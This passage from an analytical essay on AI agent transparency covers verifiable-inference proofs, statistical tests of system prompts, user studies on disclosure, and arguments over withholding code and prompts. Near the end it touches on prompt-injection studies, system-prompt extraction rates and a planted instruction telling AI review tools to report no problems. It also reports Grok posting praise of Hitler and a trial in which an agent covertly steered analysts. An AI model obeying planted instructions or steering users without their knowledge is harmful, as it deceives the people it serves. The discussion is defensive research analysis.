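| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Computing compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured against a widely used program for running models and Solberg against a purpose-built one. Even so, proving has clearly become faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

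Neither system could simply be added to an existing chatbot. Both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences that make ordinary models hard to repeat. This version doesn't always choose the same words as the original. With Sable, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of FlashProve, none of 192 replies from a conventionally run model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number model.

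A proof may also cover less of the reply than a user expects. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a provider can cut a reply short without failing the check. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the stopping rule. But because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model.

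These proofs could be particularly useful for checking a published system prompt, because the person checking needs the whole input, including the system prompt. If xAI had supplied such proofs in July 2025, it could not have passed off the public prompt as Grok's full instructions, because a proof for the real input would have exposed the added lines and a proof for the public prompt alone would almost certainly have failed. Song's design lets a provider keep its prompt secret by committing to it in advance. Users would then learn that the prompt hadn't changed without seeing what it contained.

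Checking only a random sample of the computation takes much less computation than proving all of it. A checker who examines ten randomly chosen pieces has a 99.9% chance of finding a bad one if half the work is wrong, but a chance of under 10% if only 1% is. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses sampling on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the evidence took 12 milliseconds, while an older full-proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof. Song also uses sampling, and the system works with models as companies normally run them. Its default settings allow a provider to skip just under half the work. Stricter settings need more samples and therefore more computation.

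### Testing from outside

All of these checks except the local log need the developer's cooperation. A sceptical user can also compare a service's answers statistically with those of a known system, without seeing how the service works inside.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes *Prompt Detective*, a method from Levin and colleagues for testing whether a service is using a particular system prompt. The tester puts several questions, k times each, to both the service and the same model running with the known prompt. Software converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the two groups' average embeddings are.

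Two sets of answers from the same prompt will also differ slightly by chance. To find out by how much, the software pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups and repeats the comparison many times. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits produce averages as far apart as those of the original sets, chance is a poor explanation. When the prompts are identical, a tester who uses the usual 5% threshold will still wrongly report a difference in about one in twenty tests.

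A test that finds no difference is harder to interpret. An instruction about elections may have no effect on answers about cooking, so the result depends on which questions the tester asks. If the answers do differ, the cause could be a new model rather than a new prompt.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers in a similar way to check which model a company is serving. With an average of ten answers per question, their best test detected changes such as quantization 77.4% of the time in the median case. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for one or two of the 11. The test can't distinguish a cheaper model from a software fault, so some of the others may have had faults.

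A provider that substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time is much harder to catch. Suppose the advertised model begins 40% of its answers with a greeting and the cheaper one begins 60% that way. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, comparing about 94 answers from the service with 94 from the real model gives an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. If the provider uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the service's rate is 42%, and the same chance of detection requires about 9,500 answers from each. In general, detecting a substitution that happens one-tenth as often requires about 100 times as many answers. A provider that recognised the test questions could also use the advertised model for those alone.

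### What a match leaves open

If xAI had logged the July 7 update in full, attested the server running it and attached a valid proof to every reply, all the checks would have passed and Grok could still have posted praise of Hitler. But outsiders would have known which instructions it was following and could have started their own ablations that night.

Kroll and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their proofs show that an agency applied the same rule to everyone, but not that the rule is good. Song's guarantee likewise doesn't cover false information from an outside tool, or a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short.

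Other people's tests of an agent are more useful to users who can confirm that they have the same agent, with the same model and settings. If an evaluator finds that, in 3% of runs, the folder-tidying agent changes files the user hasn't mentioned, these users can expect about the same rate on similar folders.

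## What readers gain from seeing code and prompts

A user who has confirmed that their agent runs the published prompt might benefit in three ways from reading it. They might *understand* the agent better, and should then predict its actions more accurately. They might *trust* it more or less, which could affect whether they let it tidy a folder unattended. And they might make better *decisions*, such as backing up the folder before the agent tidies it.

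Comprehension and trust don't always increase together. In an online experiment with 199 people, an explanation that showed the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm improved comprehension but had no effect on trust. More trust is also a benefit only if the agent is reliable. A user who trusts an agent more after reading "Never delete files" in its system prompt might make the worse decision to stop keeping backups, and then lose a file.

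### How much explanation people want

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied trust among 103 people on an online course. Each had written an essay and graded it. Other learners also graded the essay, and a program adjusted the peer grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much each participant saw about this process, then combined their answers to four questions into a trust score from 0 to 6.

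| What learners saw | Trust if the grade was about as expected | Trust if the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The final grade | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and a short explanation of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The grade, the explanation and each grader's original grade | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners reported more trust when they saw the explanation, but not when they also saw the individual grades. Kizilcec concluded that designers should show "not too little and not too much". The experiment was small, with 30 to 39 people at each level before the split by expectations. Its trust score also includes a question about how well learners understood the grading, so it mixes trust with understanding. Some of the lost trust may have been reasonable, because a learner who sees that three strangers gave the same essay very different grades has learned that peer grading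 can be inconsistent.

Nobody in this experiment saw any code, so it doesn't support the conclusion that an article on the website The Living Library drew from it. The article argued that companies needn't worry about how much source code to reveal, and should explain the main factors behind a decision instead. The explanation that helped described how the program treats everyone, so it was the closest thing in the experiment to algorithmic disclosure. The individual grades were data about one case, like a run record.

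### Seeing a model and missing its mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured understanding and decisions separately in *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which multiplied features of the apartment, such as its size, by fixed numbers and added the results.

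People who saw the formula of a model with only two features were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing a formula didn't generally make people follow the model more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded people.

HassanNejad, in *Interface-Level Transparency as a Safety Intervention in Human–LLM Interaction*, compares this result with two others. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that explaining an AI system's recommendations didn't reduce overreliance, because people formed a general opinion of the system instead of judging each recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce it when the task was difficult and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*,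 found that the effect of transparency on people's use of an algorithm's advice also depends on how complex the algorithm is.

An agent's users are probably worse off than the people pricing apartments, because they can't work out what a system prompt will do the way anyone can do a two-feature sum in their head. The finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests which parts are worth showing. Users have much less to check if they can see that a sandbox setting limits the agent to one folder, since files elsewhere are safe from its commands. Seeing a line that asks the model to be careful doesn't reduce the checking they have to do.

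### What builders of agents ask for

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five were in roles such as product management and design. The interviewees gave very different answers when asked what transparency meant to them. The right-hand column below compares those answers with what a published harness and its prompts contain.

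| What builders wanted | Purpose | Do code and prompts provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open models and code, with everything needed to rerun the system | Letting others reproduce the results | Yes, apart from the models |
| What each agent knows at every moment | Finding where bad information got in | No, this needs a run record |
| A log of the tools, data and messages the agents used | Working out why something unexpected happened | No, this needs a run record |
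| A list of what the system can't do | Stopping users from relying on it too much | Only for actions that the harness blocks |
| A short summary of its purpose, strengths and weaknesses | Building users' trust | No, someone has to write it |
| Documents on training data and known biases | Audits and legal compliance | No |

One builder thought it was too early to offer transparency to ordinary users and wanted it for developers fixing faults. Another thought developers need the details but a summary is better for users.

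The catch-22 in the title came from a participant who considered transparency essential for businesses to rely on agents long term. But potential customers first want proof that the agents work, so transparency isn't their main concern when they adopt a system. They ask for it later, once they depend on the system or something has gone wrong. By then, some of the items in the table may be unavailable. A developer can still publish old code, but can't recover the context of a run if the harness didn't record it.

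Naik and colleagues interviewed a few people at one company about their opinions but didn't measure whether any form of transparency worked. The interviews are still useful as a list of what to test, and they show that little of what builders want is in the code.

### A prompt with a reading aid

HassanNejad built a prototype called ReaLLM to make system prompts easier for ordinary users to read. Users can open the whole prompt, and a side panel shows which parts may be influencing the current answer. HassanNejad hopes that a confident reply will seem more provisional when readers can see the instructions behind it.

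Many people may not want the prototype's panel when they are chatting casually. Anthropic's prompt is over 10,000 words long, and even plain sentences can depend on ideas that users don't know, such as guardrails. Users can't tell whether the prompt they see is complete, and HassanNejad thinks showing part of it could be worse than showing nothing. The panel also requires a second call to a language model for each answer, which would be expensive for a popular service.

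In that second call, the panel's model reads the prompt and the answer and guesses how they are connected, without removing a line and running the agent again. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as they would have been for the puzzle prompt, where deleting the instruction that looked most decisive changed nothing. A user who trusts the panel could end up with a false explanation that the genuine prompt seems to support.

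HassanNejad didn't test ReaLLM on users, and lists the effect of visible prompts on reliance as an open question. An experiment could show an agent's prompt to one of two groups, then ask both to predict what the agent will do. Nepal and colleagues' career agent would be a good subject because its behaviour is known. It challenged participants in 1.2% of its turns, and 72% of its replies were within the two-sentence limit.

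In an invented example, people who haven't seen the prompt expect a challenge in 5% of turns, and people who have read "ask gently challenging questions" expect one in 30%. For short replies, the forecasts are 30% without the prompt and 90% with it. A standard way to score a forecast is to average its squared distance from the outcome over all the turns, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

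```
Challenge, without prompt:    0.012 × 0.95² + 0.988 × 0.05² = 0.013
Challenge, with prompt:       0.012 × 0.70² + 0.988 × 0.30² = 0.095

Short reply, without prompt:  0.72 × 0.70² + 0.28 × 0.30² = 0.378
Short reply, with prompt:     0.72 × 0.10² + 0.28 × 0.90² = 0.234
```

Reading the prompt improves the forecast of length but makes the forecast of challenges about seven times worse. Whether disclosure appears to help or hurt people's understanding of agents therefore depends on which forecast an experiment tests. A fair test would need questions about many kinds of instruction, including some that the agent seldom follows.

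### Fifty analysts and a hidden preference

On October 27, 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial on what can happen when users don't see an agent's instructions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

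Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to extend the programme or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. For instance, an analyst could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and could include all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

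On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. If people follow the agent equally often whichever option it favours, 86% choose option A when the agent favours A and 14% choose it when the agent favours B. Herdağdelen and colleagues report this difference of 72 percentage points as the effect.

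Some analysts had expressed a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of the analysts supported extending the programme when the agent favoured this, and 36% when it didn't. In the main analysis, this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069, from what TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes as a one-tailed test). But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, since the choice of what to measure affects the numbers, and the numbers affect the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis that needs repeating, the agent's assigned preferences alone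 predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of any of this, and a manager who interviewed them afterwards would probably not have suspected that the agent had a preference. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

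Both options were reasonable, and a good argument is a reason to choose one of them, so the 86% is not an error rate. The researchers made the preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect, and they tested one task with one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so ordinary agents may influence people less. But people do follow AI suggestions that are wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always answer "I don't know". When an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions, they chose that answer much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

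The Anthropic trial shows that instructions a user never sees can determine most of the choices in a piece of expert work, even if the agent doesn't lie. Reading the agent's full instructions would have revealed the preferences, but reading the harness's code wouldn't have.

### Would telling them have helped?

Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't test disclosure, so their trial can't show whether analysts who knew about the preferences would have chosen differently. Research on human advisers gives reason to doubt it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviewed studies in which advisers disclosed a conflict of interest. Recipients generally discounted the advice too little, and some felt more pressure to accept it because refusing would imply that they distrusted the adviser. Advisers also felt freer to give biased advice after disclosing the conflict.

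Warnings to shoppers have had mixed results too. Market Business News' *Warnings did not consistently undo the influence of product lineups* describes two experiments by Felix Josua Lang and Marcel Lichters on toothbrushes and headphones. They studied an effect in which adding an inferior product to a range can make a similar one look better. Some participants read a warning that a seller might arrange the products to steer their choice. One explicit warning weakened the effect in one laboratory comparison, but the warnings didn't work consistently.

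An agent's prompt differs somewhat from both cases. An analyst may feel less awkward about rejecting a program's advice than a doctor's. A prompt can also be much more specific than a general warning. Someone who reads "favour yield per hectare" knows which decision to reconsider and can ask the agent to argue for the other option. That is a reason to expect disclosure to help more here than it did with advisers, but testing this would require running the trial with an extra group.

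According to Mediafax, the researchers also propose having the agent present both sides, asking for the expert's opinion first, and reserving certain decisions for people. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts who had already expressed a preference still switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. A written record of the first opinion would at least make the switch visible. Turner suggests using the project instruction file to make the agent spell out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This would use an instruction the user wrote to counter instructions they can't see, though Turner hasn't tested it.

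Disclosing the prompt would also do nothing about preferences that come from training, the likely source of Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. If training led Claude to favour one statistical method, Claude would steer every analyst who used it towards that method.

### Seeing and knowing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the general case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They dispute the common assumptions that seeing inside a system amounts to knowing how it works and that it lets people govern the system, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal.

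Looking at a system's parts doesn't necessarily teach anyone how it behaves. People often learn that by working with it. Some systems are too complex for even their builders to explain. Systems also change, so a reader may understand a version that no longer exists. And a company can hide something important by publishing so much that nobody finds it.

The other objections are about what people can do with what they learn. Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, and few have the time or skill. Even those who have both may have no power to change anything, and disclosure achieves little if the system's owner can ignore what they find.

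No reader could have predicted from the products' code the rates of overeager behavior that Qu and colleagues found, which supports the objections about knowledge. Those objections are reasons not to treat disclosure as sufficient, but a reader can still learn some things about an agent for certain, such as that a permission check blocks a command. Users of open-source agents also have unusual power to change what they find. They can remove a line they dislike from Codex's prompt, whereas users who dislike X's ranking weights can only complain or leave.

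### Reading on other people's behalf

Most users will never read an agent's harness, and they don't have to if someone else reads it well. If a researcher spends 100 hours on the code and publishes findings that 100,000 users rely on, that works out to 3.6 seconds of reading per user. This is the best answer to the objection that users lack the time and skill to read code themselves. Many people learned about Claude Code's frustration detector this way, and they would never have looked for it themselves.

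Publishing code and prompts doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them. Andres Freund found the back door in the open-source XZ Utils after investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. Careful reading takes weeks, so someone has to pay for it, preferably someone other than the developer. Readers also need permission to publish their findings and a way to run the agent to test their conclusions.

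People who rely on someone else's reading of code or prompts pick up its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Anyone who relied on Hindustan Times' article about Claude Code's unreleased features would have picked up its error. If two readers each independently overlook a particular exception 20% of the time, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. Two journalists who rely on the same blog post aren't independent, so they provide much less protection against missing the exception.

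Findings must apply to the user's own copy of the agent, so a useful report names the version, model and settings. It also separates what the code guarantees from what the agent only tended to do in tests.

A user's own AI tool could check whether a report applies to their setup, because it can read the settings on their machine together with the public code. It works best on narrow questions, because a reply to a broad one like "Is this agent safe?" gives the user nothing to check. If the user asks "Can this agent delete a file without asking me?", the tool can cite the permission rule, the setting that activates it and any command that gets around it, and someone else can check each of these.

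AI tools that read prompts have weaknesses that human readers don't. A system prompt consists of instructions to a model, so a tool reviewing one has to examine the instructions without following them. A dishonest developer could even add a passage asking such tools to report that they found no problems. Two copies of one model are also likely to overlook the same things, so a second opinion should come from a different company's model, particularly if the first tool and the agent come from the same developer.

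Much like the fifty analysts, the tool's user then gets an interpretation from a fluent agent and has little reason to question it. Asking the tool for the lines of code behind each claim, and reading a few of them, would give the user some protection that the analysts didn't have.

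## Why developers withhold code and prompts

Outside readers can check an agent on other people's behalf only if they can get its code and prompts. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt, and X held back its ranking weights for about seven months in 2026 "for security reasons". The main arguments for withholding this material are that attackers would use it, people would game it, competitors would copy it, or it contains personal data. Each argument is much stronger for some parts of an agent than for others.

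### Would an attacker learn anything useful?

Attackers who know how an agent works waste less time, because they can see which tools it has and look for situations that its rules don't cover. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who gets only the names and parameters of an agent's tools, which provide specific targets even though no password has leaked.

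The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, ranks "Hidden Context Exposure" eighth out of ten security risks in the August 2026 edition of its list for language-model software. The category covers system prompts, tool descriptions and retrieved text. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and records of real incidents for one-quarter, so it mostly reflects expert opinion.

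In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP nevertheless advises developers not to treat system prompts as secrets or as security controls. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same reasoning to military ciphers in 1883, when he argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. A key is short and easy to change, but the design is slow to replace and many people have to know it.

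One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt limits a customer to $5,000 of transactions a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, an attacker who reads it learns which rule to try to make the model ignore. Reading the prompt doesn't help the attacker exceed the limit if the bank's payment system also enforces it. In the notation used for permission checks, g is then 0 for any payment over the limit, whatever the attacker knows.

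Unless a list of forbidden commands covers every case, publishing it helps attackers find the gaps. It also helps other people find them, and a developer can close a gap only after someone has reported it. Whether publication makes the list safer depends on who reads it first and how quickly the developer responds, so a developer that knows of a fault it hasn't fixed has a good reason to wait before publishing.

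Keeping a prompt secret is also difficult. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Unlike most users, attackers have a reason to try this, so secrecy may mainly hide the prompt from the people it is supposed to serve.

Some evidence suggests that inside knowledge helps attackers. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested instructions hidden in material that agents read. Attacks that used the correct names of the user and the model succeeded 4.1% more often, while wrong guesses made them slightly less successful. The experiment didn't give attackers the system prompt, which might help them more than the two names. A direct test would have the same attackers target an agent with and without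 seeing its system prompt.

A few parts of a harness have to stay secret. A password is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, the part of a system whose secrecy protects the rest, and OWASP advises developers to keep passwords out of prompts altogether. Claude Code's fake tool definitions also depended on secrecy, because anyone who knows what they look like can filter them out of recorded traffic. Security is a weak reason to withhold the rest of a harness.

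### When people can exploit a published rule

If a lender publishes its criteria, applicants may start to meet them on paper without becoming any more likely to repay. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines when this is a real danger for algorithms that make decisions about people. It treats disclosure as a strategic problem in which both those people and the decision-maker may act in their own interests.

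They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that gets people a favourable decision they don't merit. An applicant who reads the criteria and pays off a debt has become a better borrower, and one who gets a wrong record corrected has fixed a mistake. Neither is gaming. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The rule is a loose substitute for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
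2. The disclosure covers something that people can change about themselves.
3. The change costs them less than the favourable decision is worth.
4. The change improves their result without making them better qualified.

Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. It could look for a single stint of ten hours' volunteering, or for ten hours a week over five years. Suppose that an applicant with no interest in community service values the job at $10,000 more than the alternative, and an hour of free time at $20. Meeting the published rule would raise this applicant's chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points. (The dollar amounts and the 20 points are invented.)

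```
Expected gain:               0.20 × $10,000              =  $2,000

Cost of a ten-hour stint:    10 hours × $20              =    $200
Cost of five years' work:    10 × 52 × 5 hours × $20     = $52,000
```

The applicant would fake devotion if it cost $200, but not if it cost $52,000. Anyone who completed the five years just to get the job would still have given 2,600 hours to charity, which is the behaviour the charity was looking for. The charity can therefore safely publish the five-year rule. If it is afraid to publish the ten-hour rule, replacing that rule is better than keeping it secret.

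An accurate rule can still be easy to game if it relies on a sign that is only arbitrarily connected to what the rule is meant to detect. Cofone and Strandburg imagine police who identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout. The method works well until the gang finds out and moves. The fake tools in Claude Code are similar, since people can avoid them once they know about them.

Cofone and Strandburg think gaming hardly matters when a rule is very inaccurate, because the rule already rejects so many qualified people that anyone who adapts to it may only be correcting an error. This argument is less convincing for agents that search the web, because a spammer can use a program to produce ten thousand pages that fit a published ranking rule, far more than the one application a job applicant might fake. Publishing a poor rule that did some good while it was secret could make it useless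 within days.

Many agents don't deal with anyone who has a reason to game them. The folder-tidying agent works on the user's own files, and the user gains nothing by deceiving it about which ones are receipts. Gaming becomes a problem when an agent chooses between outsiders, such as sellers, job applicants or websites. If a shopping agent prefers products with "energy-saving" in the description, sellers will add the word, but if it prefers products that used less electricity in an independent laboratory's test, they will have to make more efficient products or cheat the laboratory.

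Decision-makers can also use gaming as an excuse for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg are suspicious when an organisation approves many unqualified people and then says it must keep its rule secret to prevent gaming. Gaming would only add more of the errors it already seems willing to accept.

### What a competitor gains by copying

Developers have less reason to spend years improving a harness if rivals can freely copy it in an afternoon. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument most convincing for accurate commercial systems that were expensive to develop, but they would allow secrecy only until the developer has had a fair chance to recover the investment.

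How much a rival would gain from copying a harness depends on what the harness adds. Claude Code and the far smaller mini-SWE-agent fixed about the same number of bugs in Liu and Han's larger test, so copying Claude Code would not have helped a rival fix many more. Copying it could have saved the rival a lot of work on sub-agents, memory and the interface, but a bug-fixing test doesn't measure that. The old system prompt would have helped less, because Anthropic later cut most of it for its newer models.

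The accidental release of Claude Code's source in March 2026 gave competitors this opportunity. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law that covered more than 8,100 copies and related projects, many of which contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic said it had not meant the notice to be so broad and withdrew most of it.

Within hours of the leak, a developer began rebuilding the agent's core design in other programming languages. The result, Claw Code, received 146,000 stars on GitHub in under 48 hours. (Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval.) Although takedown notices could remove copies of the leaked code, programmers still had what they had learned from it. Copyright protects the code as written, but Cofone and Strandburg note that it doesn't stop a competitor from independently implementing the same algorithm.

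Stars show interest rather than lost sales, and Anthropic was still regularly updating Claude Code in September. The leak may have done more harm by showing competitors what Anthropic was planning, including unreleased features such as KAIROS. That is a reason to leave unfinished features out of a public release, but not to withhold code that customers already run.

### Is a system prompt a trade secret?

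In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable steps to protect it. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by examining it, is normally a proper means. System prompts fit this definition awkwardly because users can sometimes get the prompt by asking the product for it.

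OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for medical professionals, sued Pathway Medical in February 2025, accusing the company of using stolen medical credentials to access the assistant and then prompting it to reveal its system prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). In June, OpenEvidence brought similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health. It called the prompt the "crown jewels" of its model, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). Pathway argued that questioning a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* describes that argument as potentially strong.

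The cases are ending without a clear answer. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). It settled with Veracity Health a week later. On October 15, 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (2026)).

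Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, ask whether the contents of an AI product are still hard to find out if users can get them by asking. They report that companies compare their prompts to compiled software, whose source code can remain a trade secret after the public has bought the program. One weakness in the comparison is that recovering source code from a compiled program takes skill and seldom yields the original text, while a model may print its prompt in plain English. A developer suing a rival over its prompt would probably have a better case if the developer had tried to stop the model from revealing it and the rival had lied to get access.

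A developer that publishes nothing still can't count on the courts to remedy a leak, because it has to show that a rival obtained its secret wrongly. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time. xAI had accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to take confidential information, including source code. The judge held that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

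### Why some companies publish their agents

OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish the code of coding agents that compete with Claude Code. One likely reason is that they also develop the models these agents use. OpenAI's agent, Codex, sends requests to OpenAI's models by default, so OpenAI can earn money from people who use the free agent, and even from some who copy its code. Outside programmers can also report faults in the published code and contribute improvements.

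Openness can also help sales. OWASP's *Resources Library* presents its new Agent Control Standard as a response to businesses' need to inspect and trace agents, because they can't rely on "black-box agents". But one of Naik and colleagues' interviewees observed that customers ask about transparency only after they have adopted an agent. If that is typical, commercial pressure to publish may be weakest when customers are choosing a product.

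OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a chatbot and a coding agent, but they also make opposite choices about which prompts to publish, so secrecy can't be essential to competing in either market. But a company may publish mainly the parts it values least. OpenAI, for example, doesn't publish its model weights or what its server adds to Codex's context.

If a small company rents its model from someone else, its harness and prompts may be most of what it owns, and customers who copy them don't need to keep paying it. This is the best commercial case for secrecy, but it also raises the question of whether the company is selling much more than a prompt.

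### Other people's data

Prompts can contain information about people who have no say in whether a developer publishes it. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) lists employee names and customer identifiers among the things that leak from system prompts, and compares the consequences to those of a data breach. It recommends keeping customer details out of the reusable template and adding them to the context only when a request needs them.

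This also makes the prompt easier to publish, because a developer can release the template without the data:

```
Template:      You are helping {name}. Notes from past sessions: {memory}
Filled in:     You are helping Dana. Notes from past sessions:
               Dana's manager is on sick leave until May.
```

The template shows readers that the agent stores notes and gives them to the model, but reveals nothing about Dana or the manager. Dana needs the filled-in version to find out why the agent postponed a meeting. Dana can look at it privately, but the manager might object if Dana sent it to a researcher.

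Deleting names does not always hide people's identities. Everyone in Dana's office may know which manager is on sick leave, just as students could identify the tennis players in BuzzFeed's anonymised data. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to restrict access to run records, memories and training data. It can also justify withholding a trained model, which may reveal some of its training data. It is rarely a reason to withhold a harness, unless someone has put personal data in the code.

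### Between full publication and secrecy

Since each argument applies to only part of an agent, a developer can withhold that part, or show it to fewer people, and publish the rest. Cofone and Strandburg discuss most of these options:

| Option | Which concern it addresses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: publish the text with some lines removed | Personal data, passwords, decoys, rules that are easy to game | The effect of the missing lines, and any proof that the developer removed them for a good reason |
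| Delayed release | Copying, and faults that the developer is still repairing | The chance to check the version they are using now |
| Confidential access for auditors | Copying, gaming and some security risks | The ability to check for themselves or run their own experiments |
| Public error rates with confidential code | Copying and gaming | The causes of errors, and any guarantees they could have found in the code |
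| A general description of the design | Copying and gaming | Exact limits and wording |

Redaction works best if the developer marks each gap and gives a reason for it, so that readers can judge whether the reason fits. Anthropic could have justified removing the fake tools from a public copy of Claude Code on security grounds. Removing the code that logs signs of users' frustration would have been harder to justify, since publishing it exposes nobody's data and gives attackers little help. Companies can also withhold material just to avoid embarrassment, which is harder to hide when they have to explain each gap.

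Small redactions can remove the most informative part of a disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that a lender could publish the code that processes an applicant's payment history without the weight it gives to each item, so readers would learn which items count but not how much. X's January release also left out the weights, so nobody could have used it to work out whether a provocative post would rank above a popular photo.

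Releasing a prompt after a delay is more useful if the developer publishes a hash of the prompt on the day it goes into use. When the text comes out six months later, anyone can confirm that the developer hasn't edited it since. Researchers could then reconstruct an incident like Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, though too late to help people who were using Grok that week.

Auditors can read everything without passing it on to competitors or people who might game the system. But Cofone and Strandburg warn that an auditor may become too friendly with the company that pays for the audit. Auditors may also need to understand both the software and the field it works in. An auditor who knows only software could confirm that a medical agent follows its dosage rules without noticing that a dosage is wrong.

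Cofone and Strandburg would start with public error rates, broken down by type of error and by group. Suppose that two permission checks, both of which rely on a model, each review 1,000 tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls allowed | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Harmless calls blocked | 45 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
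| Overall error rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The overall rates are the same, but check B lets through five times as many dangerous calls. Someone who plans to leave an agent unattended would want check A, and could choose it without seeing the code for either.

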